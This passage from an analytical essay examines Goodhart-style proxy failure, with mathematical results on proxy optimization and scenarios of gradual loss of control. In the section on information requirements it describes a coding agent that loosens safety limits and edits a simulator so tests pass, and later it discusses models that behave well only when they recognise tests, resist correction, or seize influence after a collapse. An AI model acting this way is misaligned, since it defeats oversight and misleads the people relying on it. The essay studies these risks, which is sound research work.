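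Caps are fairer to newcomers than reputation is, since everyone gets the same allowance. However, an inexperienced author whose paper is rejected for an avoidable mistake loses half of that month's allowance. Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time volunteers have rather than on how much science is being done. Researchers with automated laboratories and AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days, so the cap may also hold back good work. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

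In 2025 arXiv had already begun requiring review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere first. This rule restores a real check, but it shifts the work of reading these papers to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are often volunteers too.

### Whether institutions can still notice failures

If AI-written material takes up the time of reviewers and security teams, they may also miss failures that have nothing to do with AI. Some channels for reporting flaws have already closed temporarily. The Internet Bug Bounty, which covers widely used free software, paused new reports, according to SecurityWeek. The curl project accepted none in July 2026 so that its team could rest, though Stenberg acknowledged that attackers were unlikely to stop during that month.

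The pressure on curl grew again after the break. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* that about ten new reports arrived each day for several days in October. Later that month, the team made reports of low or medium severity public so that more people could help with them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws. On 5 November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had asked to join sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

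AI also makes many kinds of evidence easier to produce, all at the same time. An employer who did not trust cover letters might once have looked at an applicant's published code or papers instead, but AI can help produce those too.

There is also good evidence for the opposing view, that people have always gamed measures and others have always replaced those measures. Employers on Freelancer.com began to give written applications less weight soon after ChatGPT's release, and the share of completed jobs hardly changed. The accuracy of reports to curl recovered within months. AI has also made checking easier, and AI tools that scan curl's code led to 200 to 300 fixes in less than a year.

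Some of the overload comes from institutions noticing more failures than before. The curl team can fix each real flaw that someone reports, and in May Stenberg wrote that nobody had found a high-severity flaw in curl since October 2023. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, commented on *High-Quality Chaos* that some of the bugs AI was finding were more than ten years old, and expected the work to ease once the backlog was gone.

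The curl case suggests that the accuracy of reports can recover faster than a team's capacity to deal with them. The curl team had more than four times as many real vulnerabilities to handle as in 2024, without a comparable increase in maintainers. When people can't quickly check a claim, such as one about a worker's ability or a paper's importance, accuracy may not recover, and they will rely more on whether the person making the claim is already established.

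None of these cases shows that overload caused anyone to miss a serious failure. A growing delay between the report of a serious flaw and its repair would be better evidence. The curl team has tried to prevent such delays by keeping a private channel for severe flaws. But in Stenberg's experience, reporters almost never understate a flaw's severity. Over the last few years, more than 90% of submissions have quickly turned out to be less than severe. If reporters keep overstating severity, minor flaws could fill the private channel too.

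## Mathematical conditions under which maximizing a proxy ruins the real goal

None of the cases so far came close to a catastrophe, but a process that has done limited harm might do much more if it continued. Several theorems give conditions under which maximizing a proxy must eventually damage the true goal. Some concern proxies that leave out something valuable, and others concern proxies that measure the right thing with errors.

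### Features missing from the proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features that people value, each with a minimum level. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point one feature can rise only if another falls. The proxy depends on only some of the features. A robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

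If this process settles into a final state, every feature missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources without affecting the proxy, and those resources could raise a feature the proxy includes. The proxy could therefore still go up, so the process would not have finished.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement quality are the easiest to measure, so the company maximizes those two. Suppose the features start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. As the company shifts resources evenly from the last two features to the first two, the total rises to 20,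 when all four equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality are both 7.07 and the other two are zero.

The proof concerns only the sequence of states the world passes through, so it doesn't require a robot or any other agent. The sequence could equally come from a company that keeps whichever ranking scores best. However, the proof does assume that the process reaches the highest possible proxy value.

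### When the final state is worse than the first

Even a feature at its minimum may be a price worth paying. Neth illustrates this with two features, x and y, which might stand for happiness and beauty. The true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the limit on resources is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with x and y at least 0.

The highest possible x is log₂ 19, or about 4.25, which requires y to be 0. The table shows one route there from the state (3, 3).

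| State (x, y) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 6 |
| (4.17, 1) | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The true value rises at first, while there are spare resources, and then falls well below where it started. It drops by 1.75 points as the proxy gains its last quarter of a point. If the process starts from (2, 2) instead, it ends in the same state, but the true value there is 4.25, up from 4. In that case, maximizing the proxy is better than doing nothing, but the result is much worse than the best possible state, in which x and y are both about 3.32 and the true value is 6.64.

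Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried to identify when harm is certain. Their condition is that the set of states that are achievable with the available resources and have at least a given true value is compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either unachievable or worse than that value. They prove that maximizing any incomplete proxy then reduces true value below any given level, provided that some feature missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

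Neth objects that the result depends heavily on this proviso. The example with x and y satisfies compactness, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off, because y can't fall below 0. If y could fall to −10, the true value would end at about −5.7. Compactness alone is therefore not enough to show that maximizing a proxy will do harm.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes too much, since it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. For instance, the true value in the example could be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how the states rank. Maximizing x from (3, 3) would still make things worse, but compactness would no longer hold.

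Neth proposes two conditions instead:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some missing feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Minimal Balance implies that maximizing the proxy will miss the best state. Actual Balance implies that maximizing the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are now. In the example, Minimal Balance holds at every starting point, while Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2). Both conditions depend only on which states are better than others, so neither requires assigning exact numbers to true value.

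Actual Balance is plausible for many proxies. A university department whose papers had no significance at all would probably be worse than today's, however many it published. But the condition can hold whether the loss is small or large. For a catastrophe, the feature the proxy leaves out must be able to fall to a level that is itself catastrophic, which is more plausible for people's safety than for the variety of posts in a feed.

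### Changing the proxy along the way

These results concern a proxy that never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that updating the proxy over time can keep improving the world. At each stage, the proxy should contain the features that currently add the most to the true value per unit of resources. As long as the process does not waste resources, small increases in such a proxy also increase the true value.

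In Neth's example, the lower feature is easier to raise. If the world starts at (1, 4), with a true value of 5, maximizing x helps until x and y are both 3.32. Raising x further lowers the true value, so somebody has to intervene at that point. The theorem therefore limits how far the process may move before people can revise the proxy.

Neth points out that this remedy assumes the original problem is already solved, because people would have to measure everything they care about to know which features to include next. Using several proxies at once can help, but all of them may omit the same feature.

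### Light and heavy tails

A proxy that includes every feature of the true goal can also fail, because it measures that goal with error. How badly it fails depends largely on the tail of the error distribution, which is heavy if very large errors are fairly common and light if they quickly become rare, as in a normal distribution.

Suppose half of products are good, with a true value of 1, and half are worthless, with a value of 0. A company measures each product's value plus an independent error and keeps only products that score above a threshold. The table shows the share of kept products that are good under three error distributions: a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1.

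| Score must exceed | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |

A normally distributed error of more than 5 is about 100 times rarer than one of more than 4, so a product that scores above 5 is almost certainly good. A power-law error of more than 10 is nearly as common as one of more than 9, so a score above 10 is weak evidence of the product's quality. Being more selective therefore helps in the first case, makes no difference in the second and does harm in the third.

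*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves similar results for several distributions and gives a rough rule for power-law errors. Under this rule, if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top half of candidates can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

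This rule is too pessimistic if the goal also has a heavy tail. In one of their examples, the rule sets the limit at about the top 0.4%, but selection becomes harmful only beyond roughly the top one in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, stronger selection keeps helping, because the highest scores mostly belong to exceptionally good candidates.

Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard. Developers often penalize a model during training for moving too far from its original behaviour, measured by KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if rewards have a heavy tail, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in its answers. Suppose one answer in a million mistakenly earns a million points. If training makes such answers 100 times as common, the average reward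 rises by 99 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0004.

Real reward models do not seem to behave this way. Kwa and colleagues examined two and found that the scores of ordinary answers had light tails. They also searched for text with high scores. If a model had used the best text they found in 1% of its answers, its average reward would have risen by less than 0.03, at a higher KL divergence than choosing the best of a million answers.

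Even a heavy-tailed error does only limited damage if it is independent of the goal. Under extreme selection, the highest scores reflect error, so the selected candidates are about as good as a random sample. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic* compares this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses a skill but doesn't become much worse than chance. Losing the benefit of selection matters, but it is a catastrophe in the ordinary sense only if the average candidate is already disastrous.

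### When worse options get larger errors

Selection can do much more harm if the measure overrates bad options more than good ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers.

| Answer | How often the model writes it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

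The reward seems trustworthy in normal use because it ranks A above B, and C is rare. A single random answer has an average quality of 0.74. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of four answers, the average rises to 0.84, but with 100 answers it falls to 0.47, because the set usually includes C, which gets the highest score. No reward in this example is extreme, so light tails don't guarantee that selection is safe. In the best-of-n experiments, reward models overrated unusual answers, so this kind of error explains the falls in quality better than heavy tails do.

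This kind of harm has no general limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the proxy's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but very large errors are more common for worse options. As selection on the proxy becomes stronger, the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens when the goal and the error are both normal but correlated. For a high threshold m on the measure, the expected goal among the selected candidates is about

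m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. If a = 4, b = 1 and c = −1, the goal rises by one point for every point on the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that the result is positive. Without this assumption, the same formula can give the opposite result. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the goal falls by a quarter of a point for every point on the threshold. Clickbait might work like this if the worst articles get the most undeserved clicks.

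In the heavy-tailed example, errors are large when the goal's value is low, so selection drives the goal towards its minimum of zero. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the error's tail is lighter. At a threshold of 10, the goal's average value falls from 1 to about 0.01 if the chance of an error above x is 1/x², but to about 0.001 if that chance is 1/x³. How the error depends on the goal can therefore matter as much as how heavy the error's tail is.

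El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender controlled by a single number, which sets how far its suggestions move after each response from a user. The user's stated preferences drift towards whatever they have already seen, and the measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction, which was the goal. Yet the setting with the highest measured score achieved a true satisfaction of only 986, while the highest achieved by any setting was 56,539. The size of this gap depends on the formula for satisfaction, which gives a suggestion that misses the user's preference by 0.01 only an eleventh of the score of a perfect one. But the example shows that choosing among very simple systems by their measured scores can lose almost all the value.

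### How much information a safe proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how precisely a designer must describe the true goal for a fixed proxy to be safe. The paper's proxy scores outcomes rather than actions, and a highly capable system learns how the world works and chooses whatever has the highest expected score.

One definition of catastrophe sets a threshold between two outcomes and counts any result below it as catastrophic. The first outcome comes from a system that knows nothing about the world, which is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot with random controls that falls over. The second comes from a system that skilfully pursues a random goal, which might rearrange the world into something people would hate.

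For example, an electricity company might reward a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down to prevent damage, so the agent loosens the safety limits, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but it could not list every possible trick in advance.

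Under the theorem, a safe proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true goal. D measures how hard it is to identify an acceptable outcome, and p is the highest average chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to rank enough acceptable outcomes highly for at least one of them to be possible.

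Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and skilful pursuit of a random goal is worth about 0.001, after allowing for its variability. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is a lot to write by hand but small for a training dataset. Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be prohibitive, because describing one outcome in their coding example might take terabytes and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

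The theorem does not establish such large figures, because D would reach terabytes only if acceptable outcomes were almost inconceivably rare. That may be true of complete records of everything that happens, but it is less obvious for broad results, such as whether the lights stay on. The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement stays high if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

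Their other main result is more encouraging. If some uninformed strategies are better than others, then however little information a designer can provide, a system optimizing some proxy at some positive level of pressure will do better than an uninformed one. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". A rough proxy can therefore be useful if the system pursuing it is not too capable. The theorem proves that a suitable level of pressure exists but doesn't show how to find it.

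### Training, product tests and markets

The theorem about missing features can apply to any process that keeps increasing the same proxy, but it only describes the long run and doesn't specify how soon the damage would occur. In Neth's example, starting from (3, 3), the true value stays at or above 6 on the route in the table until the process has achieved 80% of the possible increase in x. A process that stopped before then would leave the true value no lower than it was at the start.

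Training often stops early, and it usually penalizes moving too far from the original model. Product tests apply even less optimization pressure. Picking the best of five versions of a chatbot produces a KL divergence of at most 0.81, too little to find very rare behaviour. But the selection accumulates over successive versions if the measure stays the same.

Markets are the most persistent of these processes because no one is in charge of stopping them. Their measures change, but a new measure helps only if it includes what the old one left out. A company that switches from counting likes to counting comments still doesn't count how hostile the comments are. But companies control only part of what happens to the people they affect. Families, schools and governments may protect a feature that companies neglect and so keep it from reaching its minimum. Neth accepts that such influences could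 prevent proxy failure but thinks it unwise to rely on them.

The results about errors describe a single choice among candidates rather than a long series of steps, so they apply most directly to product tests and leaderboards. But nobody knows the shape of the relevant tails, or whether worse products get larger errors. A company could compare its measure with careful assessments of ordinary products, but the errors that matter most are those for rare products with extreme scores.

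The theorem about information applies least well here, because it assumes a system that knows its environment thoroughly and finds the best possible strategy, which no A/B test or market does. Marklund and colleagues note that the theorem also doesn't directly cover today's typical AI systems, because developers stop training early and then keep the model fixed, so the model isn't explicitly maximizing an objective when people use it. Some researchers worry that such models may still behave as if they were maximizing one.

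*Take Goodhart Seriously* draws a stronger conclusion from the results about tails, arguing that harmful over-optimization is a plausible default for general-purpose AI because a proxy for complex human preferences omits so much. These omissions are a reason for concern, but they do not prove the claim, because they do not by themselves make extreme errors common. The paper's argument for an irreversible loss of control also assumes that increasingly agentic models will try to preserve themselves and resist correction. Without that assumption, optimizing the proxy could still do more and more damage, but the model would not prevent people from stopping the process.

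## Scenarios in which the process alone leads to catastrophe

The theorems show what happens when a process keeps increasing a flawed proxy, but not why people would let it continue. Three scenarios offer explanations. In all three, people lose control of their future, and in two, humanity may die out. None begins with an AI system plotting against anyone, but goal-directed systems may enter later, and italics in the numbered steps below mark where they do. We can then ask whether the outcome would be the same if every model only did its assigned task and had no goals of its own.

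### Goals that are easy to measure

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano begins his scenario with two tasks. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But trial and error can't tell Bob whether voting for Alice will help create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can check the answer quickly. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, examines how this difference could lead to a permanent loss of control. The scenario runs roughly as follows:

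1. People find it easier to pursue goals they can measure quickly, such as profit or reported crime, than goals such as prosperity or safety.
2. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try huge numbers of strategies against a measure.
3. Companies, police forces and governments give AI systems proxies to pursue, and let them make more and more decisions. *Christiano has in mind systems that understand the world and pursue goals, but this step only requires systems that score well.*
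4. The proxies come apart from the real goals. A police force might reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints, for example. For a while, people respond with better measures and new restrictions.
5. The problems become too complicated for people to fix, so they use AI for that job too and judge its work by another proxy.
6. People can no longer change course. *Systems that resist correction may be part of the reason.*

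This scenario need not kill anyone. Clarke points out that the harm is the loss of people's ability to shape the future, so the scenario is an existential catastrophe only if they get stuck in it. Some readers imagine that daily life would be comfortable for everyone, while others expect a world worse than today's.

Clarke gives five reasons why people might get stuck. Three would cause delay. An organization that gives up a useful proxy falls behind its rivals, people who profit from the system lobby to keep it, and others honestly doubt that anything is wrong. The other two could make the delay permanent. Society may no longer function without the AI systems, and the systems may oppose change, which is the only one of the five reasons that requires models with goals.

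Predictive policing shows why such scenarios are open to doubt. American police departments have crime targets and limited budgets, so they keep using cheap software that is biased against people of colour. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied to Clarke that people might not prefer policing without the software if it meant more crime, higher costs and human bias. Clarke accepted this, but worried that using such software now could set a precedent for relying on more powerful systems.

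The historical precedents also differ in whether they involved an opponent. When the British colonized New Zealand, each Māori chief needed guns, and trade with the British at first made the Māori better off. The British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. Shah finds this comparison apt, but the British had their own goals, so it mainly supports the version with goal-directed systems. The adoption of farming is a closer match for a process without an opponent. Farming arguably made people's lives worse, but it was more productive, and people lost the skills needed to return to hunting and gathering.

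Even if models had no goals, dependence on them could keep people in a bad situation for a long time. Whether it could do so forever is less clear, since people could replace the systems one at a time if none resisted. Christiano has written that he expects the problem to become permanent mainly through misaligned systems that seek power, and he did not intend his scenario as a story about models without goals.

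Sceptics doubt that people would push easily measured goals so far. They think people try a new method on everything, notice where it fails and stop using it there. For example, George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm in the late 1940s to solve linear programs efficiently, used it to plan his own diet. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar and, when he took vinegar off the list, 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

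But Dantzig could read the recommendation before eating anything, whereas an autonomous system may act before anyone sees its plan. Bad results in law enforcement or finance would also be much harder to recognize than a diet of vinegar. The story is still a fair challenge to step 4, because it shows that people do not automatically accept whatever scores best.

Another objection is that an AI system would need a broad understanding of people and institutions to hide a rise in crime from independent surveys. With that understanding, it could presumably also learn a vague goal such as keeping people safe. Christiano answers that developers would still choose among such systems by results they can measure, so they might select one that understands perfectly well what people want but does whatever evaluators rate highly. This answer is plausible, but it assumes systems that are far from inert.

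### Companies that no longer need people

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by Andrew Critch, describes processes that continue regardless of who carries out each part. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep walking and that person catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than that friend's alone.

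Critch applies the idea to competition between companies in a scenario he calls the production web:

1. Companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers let it do most of their work.
2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry.
3. Automated companies in construction, materials, manufacturing and utilities trade with one another until they need nothing from other companies. They replace their remaining workers, on generous terms.
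4. Each company seems to maximize production in its industry, but its real objectives are spread through a large trained network that people can't interpret. *Goal-directed systems enter here.*
5. Regulators can't follow the companies' dealings, and courts find no harm to consumers because goods are cheap and plentiful. Even the boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.
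6. People realize that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, but they depend on the companies and can't shut them down. *The companies' facilities are by now well defended.*
7. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people die out.

The order of events can change without changing the result. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with looser rules attract so much business that stricter countries have to relax theirs. Making one company's AI safer would therefore achieve little if a less careful company took its place. Critch thinks people probably need both safer systems and weaker competitive pressure.

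Christiano disputes this scenario, although it resembles his own. He asks at what point a company whose AI serves its shareholders would act against them. Such a company might invest heavily and automate everything, but it would do so to benefit its owners, who need food and air. An AI chief executive that cared about the owners would also warn the board about where things were heading.

Critch replied that the board might give up these conversations. Regular meetings with the board keep an AI chief executive close to what the owners want, but they also slow the company down. Each board therefore allows fewer meetings, while wishing the others would stop doing the same. Even if each of a million successive decisions preserved 99.99% of what the owners wanted, almost nothing would remain at the end. Christiano, however, considers a system that keeps its board happy while drifting away from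 what the board really wants a standard example of misaligned AI, which would mean that the scenario depends on the models.

They also disagree about how much looking after people puts companies at a disadvantage. Suppose one owner reinvests 95% of income and spends the rest on human needs, while everyone else reinvests 99%. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, the owner's wealth will have grown about 6,900-fold by the time everyone else's has grown 10,000-fold, so the owner's share of the total falls by only about 31%. Critch accepts that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but thinks ruthless companies could gain a decisive lead early on. The calculation doesn't rule this out, because it leaves out any advantage from making decisions faster.

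Governments could also intervene. A few large powers control much of the world economy, and they already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than human extinction. They could bargain with each other, as nuclear powers have done. Critch fears the change would be too gradual to prompt such a bargain. A culture of ruthless automation might develop in one country and make it richer, and rivals might copy that culture before their leaders saw any reason to negotiate.

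Even if no model had goals, the first three steps could still happen, because they require only useful software and owners who want profit. The last two are much harder to explain, because the owners would suffocate along with everyone else and so would have a strong reason to order the software to stop. A simple rule to reinvest all income could do as much damage as a goal, but only if the owners had lost the power to change the rule.

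Critch's shorter story, about a "flash war", is a better example because no model in it has goals. Two hostile countries build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons, and each sets its system to respond to an attack with total destruction. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but they have instructions to retaliate, and a false alarm leads to the same result.

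One objection is that a system good enough to control nuclear weapons would predict this danger and warn its owners. But leaders might wrongly assume that a system that outperforms them at other tasks is also good at this one. The story shows that a rivalry can be deadly without goal-directed machines. It is weaker evidence about the danger of over-optimized proxies, because a faulty alarm and a policy of retaliation are enough to start the war.

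### Societies that no longer need people

A loss of control could also begin with ordinary job losses. According to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well at present, largely because they can't function without them. The argument can be set out in seven steps:

1. People influence these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply because the systems need their labour, taxes and cooperation.
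2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in most roles. Companies and states that keep relying on people fall behind.
3. People earn less from work, so their needs have less effect on what the economy produces.
4. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI profits and automate their armies, police forces and offices. They have less reason to keep citizens content.
5. AI systems create and spread more of the culture, including ideas that harm people.
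6. These changes reinforce one another. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes them richer still.
7. People lose any real influence and may eventually be unable to obtain basic necessities. *AI systems that command resources and compete for land and energy would make this much more likely.*

Pay for work has held steady at around 60% of American economic output, and consumer spending at around 70%. If AI replaced most workers, people would need some other income to keep their influence as consumers. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs. They think even relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward its own ends.

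Reversing the process would be difficult because it weakens the means people would use to reverse it. A strike achieves little if machines do the work, and soldiers can't refuse an order if machines have replaced them. Early prosperity could also hide the danger. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all tasks.

Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Harmful ideologies have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear too. AI could remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and mostly harmless example, "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations online, the posts became part of later training data, and models from other companies began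 to slip easily into similar behaviour. The character could spread this way without any model intending it. Most companies now train or instruct their products to avoid it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy system to correct an unhealthy one may only move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and shares the money with everyone, citizens come to rely on government payments while the government no longer needs their taxes. The researchers compare this to states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Institutions built beforehand may therefore survive even when a state depends less on its citizens.

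History also gives some reason to doubt that people are safe only while others need them. Britain gave up the slave trade at great expense, although enslaved people had little power to force it to. Much of the pressure came from Britons who objected on moral grounds. But they had influence over their government, which people lose in this scenario. Similarly, states support pensioners without needing their labour, but pensioners and their working relatives can vote.

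Most of the early steps in this scenario would still happen if no AI system had aims of its own, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that each system might do just what its operator asked. The ending would probably be different, because people would still own the systems and give them orders. A small group of owners or officials might then hold nearly all the power, which could be catastrophic for everyone else but would leave some people in control. All of humanity would lose power only if AI systems pursued aims of their own, or if events became too fast and complicated for anyone to direct.

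One objection to all three scenarios is that people already live among companies and states that can outwit any individual and often pursue profit or power instead of the public good, yet most people are far better off than their ancestors were, even if advertising sometimes tricks them into buying rubbish. But good results so far don't guarantee good results later, because pursuing a proxy such as profit can help people up to a point and then harm them. Companies have also needed people as workers and customers until now, so their record is weak evidence about how companies that need neither would behave.

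### Whether selection produces agents

On a fourth view, goal-directed systems do the damage, but they arise from the process that selected them. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, illustrates this with an imaginary language model that has no memory, plans or wishes. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that would ask the model for a list of ideas, have it write code for each one, and run all the code.

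In the main version of the story, the user doesn't run the program. Veedrac argues that if the user did, copies of the model might improve the program step by step until it became a powerful agent that pursued paperclips. The original model would have started this without wanting anything, because its training favoured effective answers and an agent is an effective way to get things done. Many people now run models inside programs that call them repeatedly, so the user's caution is no longer typical.

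One reader objected that agency and the power to optimize can't be separated as neatly as the title suggests, because they are closely connected under any reasonable definition. The objection is fair, since a system that reliably finds new ways to reach difficult goals already has much of what people mean by agency. But the example still shows that a developer who examined only the model would miss the lasting goal that the model and the program have together.

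The second part of Christiano's essay describes another way that selection could produce agents. Training tries out many ways of thinking and keeps those that score well. If one of them belongs to a model that seeks long-term influence, that model has a reason to do well in training, because doing well gets it deployed. Its scores may therefore match those of a model that does what its developers intended. Tests for good behaviour don't solve the problem if the model can recognize them, because they favour models that are good at seeming well behaved.

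At first, these models would gain influence by being useful. Later, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might cause many automated systems to fail together when people could no longer manage without them. The models would then have more to gain from controlling the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate. One objection is that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a collapse. They might cause or exploit one anyway if they expected people to take their influence away, but it is unclear how well they could coordinate.

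Nobody knows how often training would produce influence-seeking models. Many different goals give a model a reason to seek influence, so training can find one of them more easily than the one goal developers intended. But training changes a model gradually, so the model may already be doing roughly the right thing by the time it is clever enough to deceive anyone.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions how strongly economic pressure favours highly goal-directed agents. A machine could tidy a house using a huge set of reflexes, such as raising its hands when it stands in the kitchen. It would usually succeed, but it would have no tendency to look for strange new ways to tidy. Grace calls such systems "weak pseudo-agents". Customers may prefer them, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen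 ways. If extreme goal-directedness causes expensive accidents, buyers have a further reason to avoid it.

Competition could push the other way. Reflexes may be enough to tidy a house, but winning an election against a rival that also uses powerful AI may require strategies nobody has tried. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Clarke's post, argues that companies, politicians and armies all gain so much from long-term planning that each has a reason to build systems capable of it, even if everyone suffers as a result. Both pressures are real, and Grace is right that their strength is an empirical question. The popularity of AI agents suggests that customers want systems that pursue a goal over many steps, but it doesn't show that they want systems that would do so whatever the consequences.

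### The steps that most need evidence

The fifth step in Christiano's first scenario, in which people become unable to repair the proxies, most needs evidence. OpenAI and Facebook were both still able to act. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, and Facebook changed its ranking for civic posts but declined to extend the change widely. Better evidence would be an institution that agreed its measure was harmful but repeatedly tried and failed to replace it because nobody understood the system well enough.

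The weakest step in the production web scenario is the sixth, in which people lose the power to stop the companies. Researchers could test whether firms that have handed much of their management to AI grow faster than firms whose boards review important decisions. They could also check whether a board that regrets handing over control can take it back. If reviews slow growth only slightly, competition gives boards little reason to abandon them.

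The argument for gradual disempowerment depends most on its first step, the claim that societies serve people largely because they need them. Researchers could test this claim by comparing how states treated their citizens before and after they stopped relying on them for taxes or military service, controlling for how democratic each state was at the start. If citizens usually kept their rights, a fall in the demand for human labour would be less dangerous than Kulveit and colleagues expect.

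## Whether feedback corrects these harms in time

The catastrophic scenarios all require people to leave a harmful process running. To correct one, somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to the measure being optimized, have a reason to act and still be able to reverse it. A company may know which measure hurts its users, for instance, but have no reason to drop it because it brings in money.

The table applies these conditions to four of the cases. The entries on engagement ranking refer to the formula Facebook introduced in January 2018.

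| | ChatGPT update | Arena scores | Engagement ranking | AI-written applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Three days, though some staff had doubts before launch | Two or three days for Llama 4's customized version; weeks for its private variants | About six months | Employers reacted soon after ChatGPT's release |
| Traced to the measure? | Provisionally, in about a week | Yes, though the site disputes the size of the effect | By Facebook's own staff; wider effects still disputed | Yes, by researchers in 2025 |
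| Reason to act | Strong: customers disliked the change | Mixed: the site needs credibility, developers want high scores | Weak: a fix could reduce engagement | Weak: an applicant who stops using AI may lose out |
| Reversible? | Yes, by restoring an earlier version | Yes, by ranking the released model | The formula is; its effects on users may not be | No, since writing stays cheap |
| Time to correction | About five days, to a version that also flattered users | About a week for Llama 4; private testing continued | Over two years, and only for civic and health posts | Not corrected; reputation partly replaced the lost signal |
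| Who bore the cost | Users | Rival developers and people who trusted the ranking | Users, publishers and perhaps the wider public | Mostly workers |

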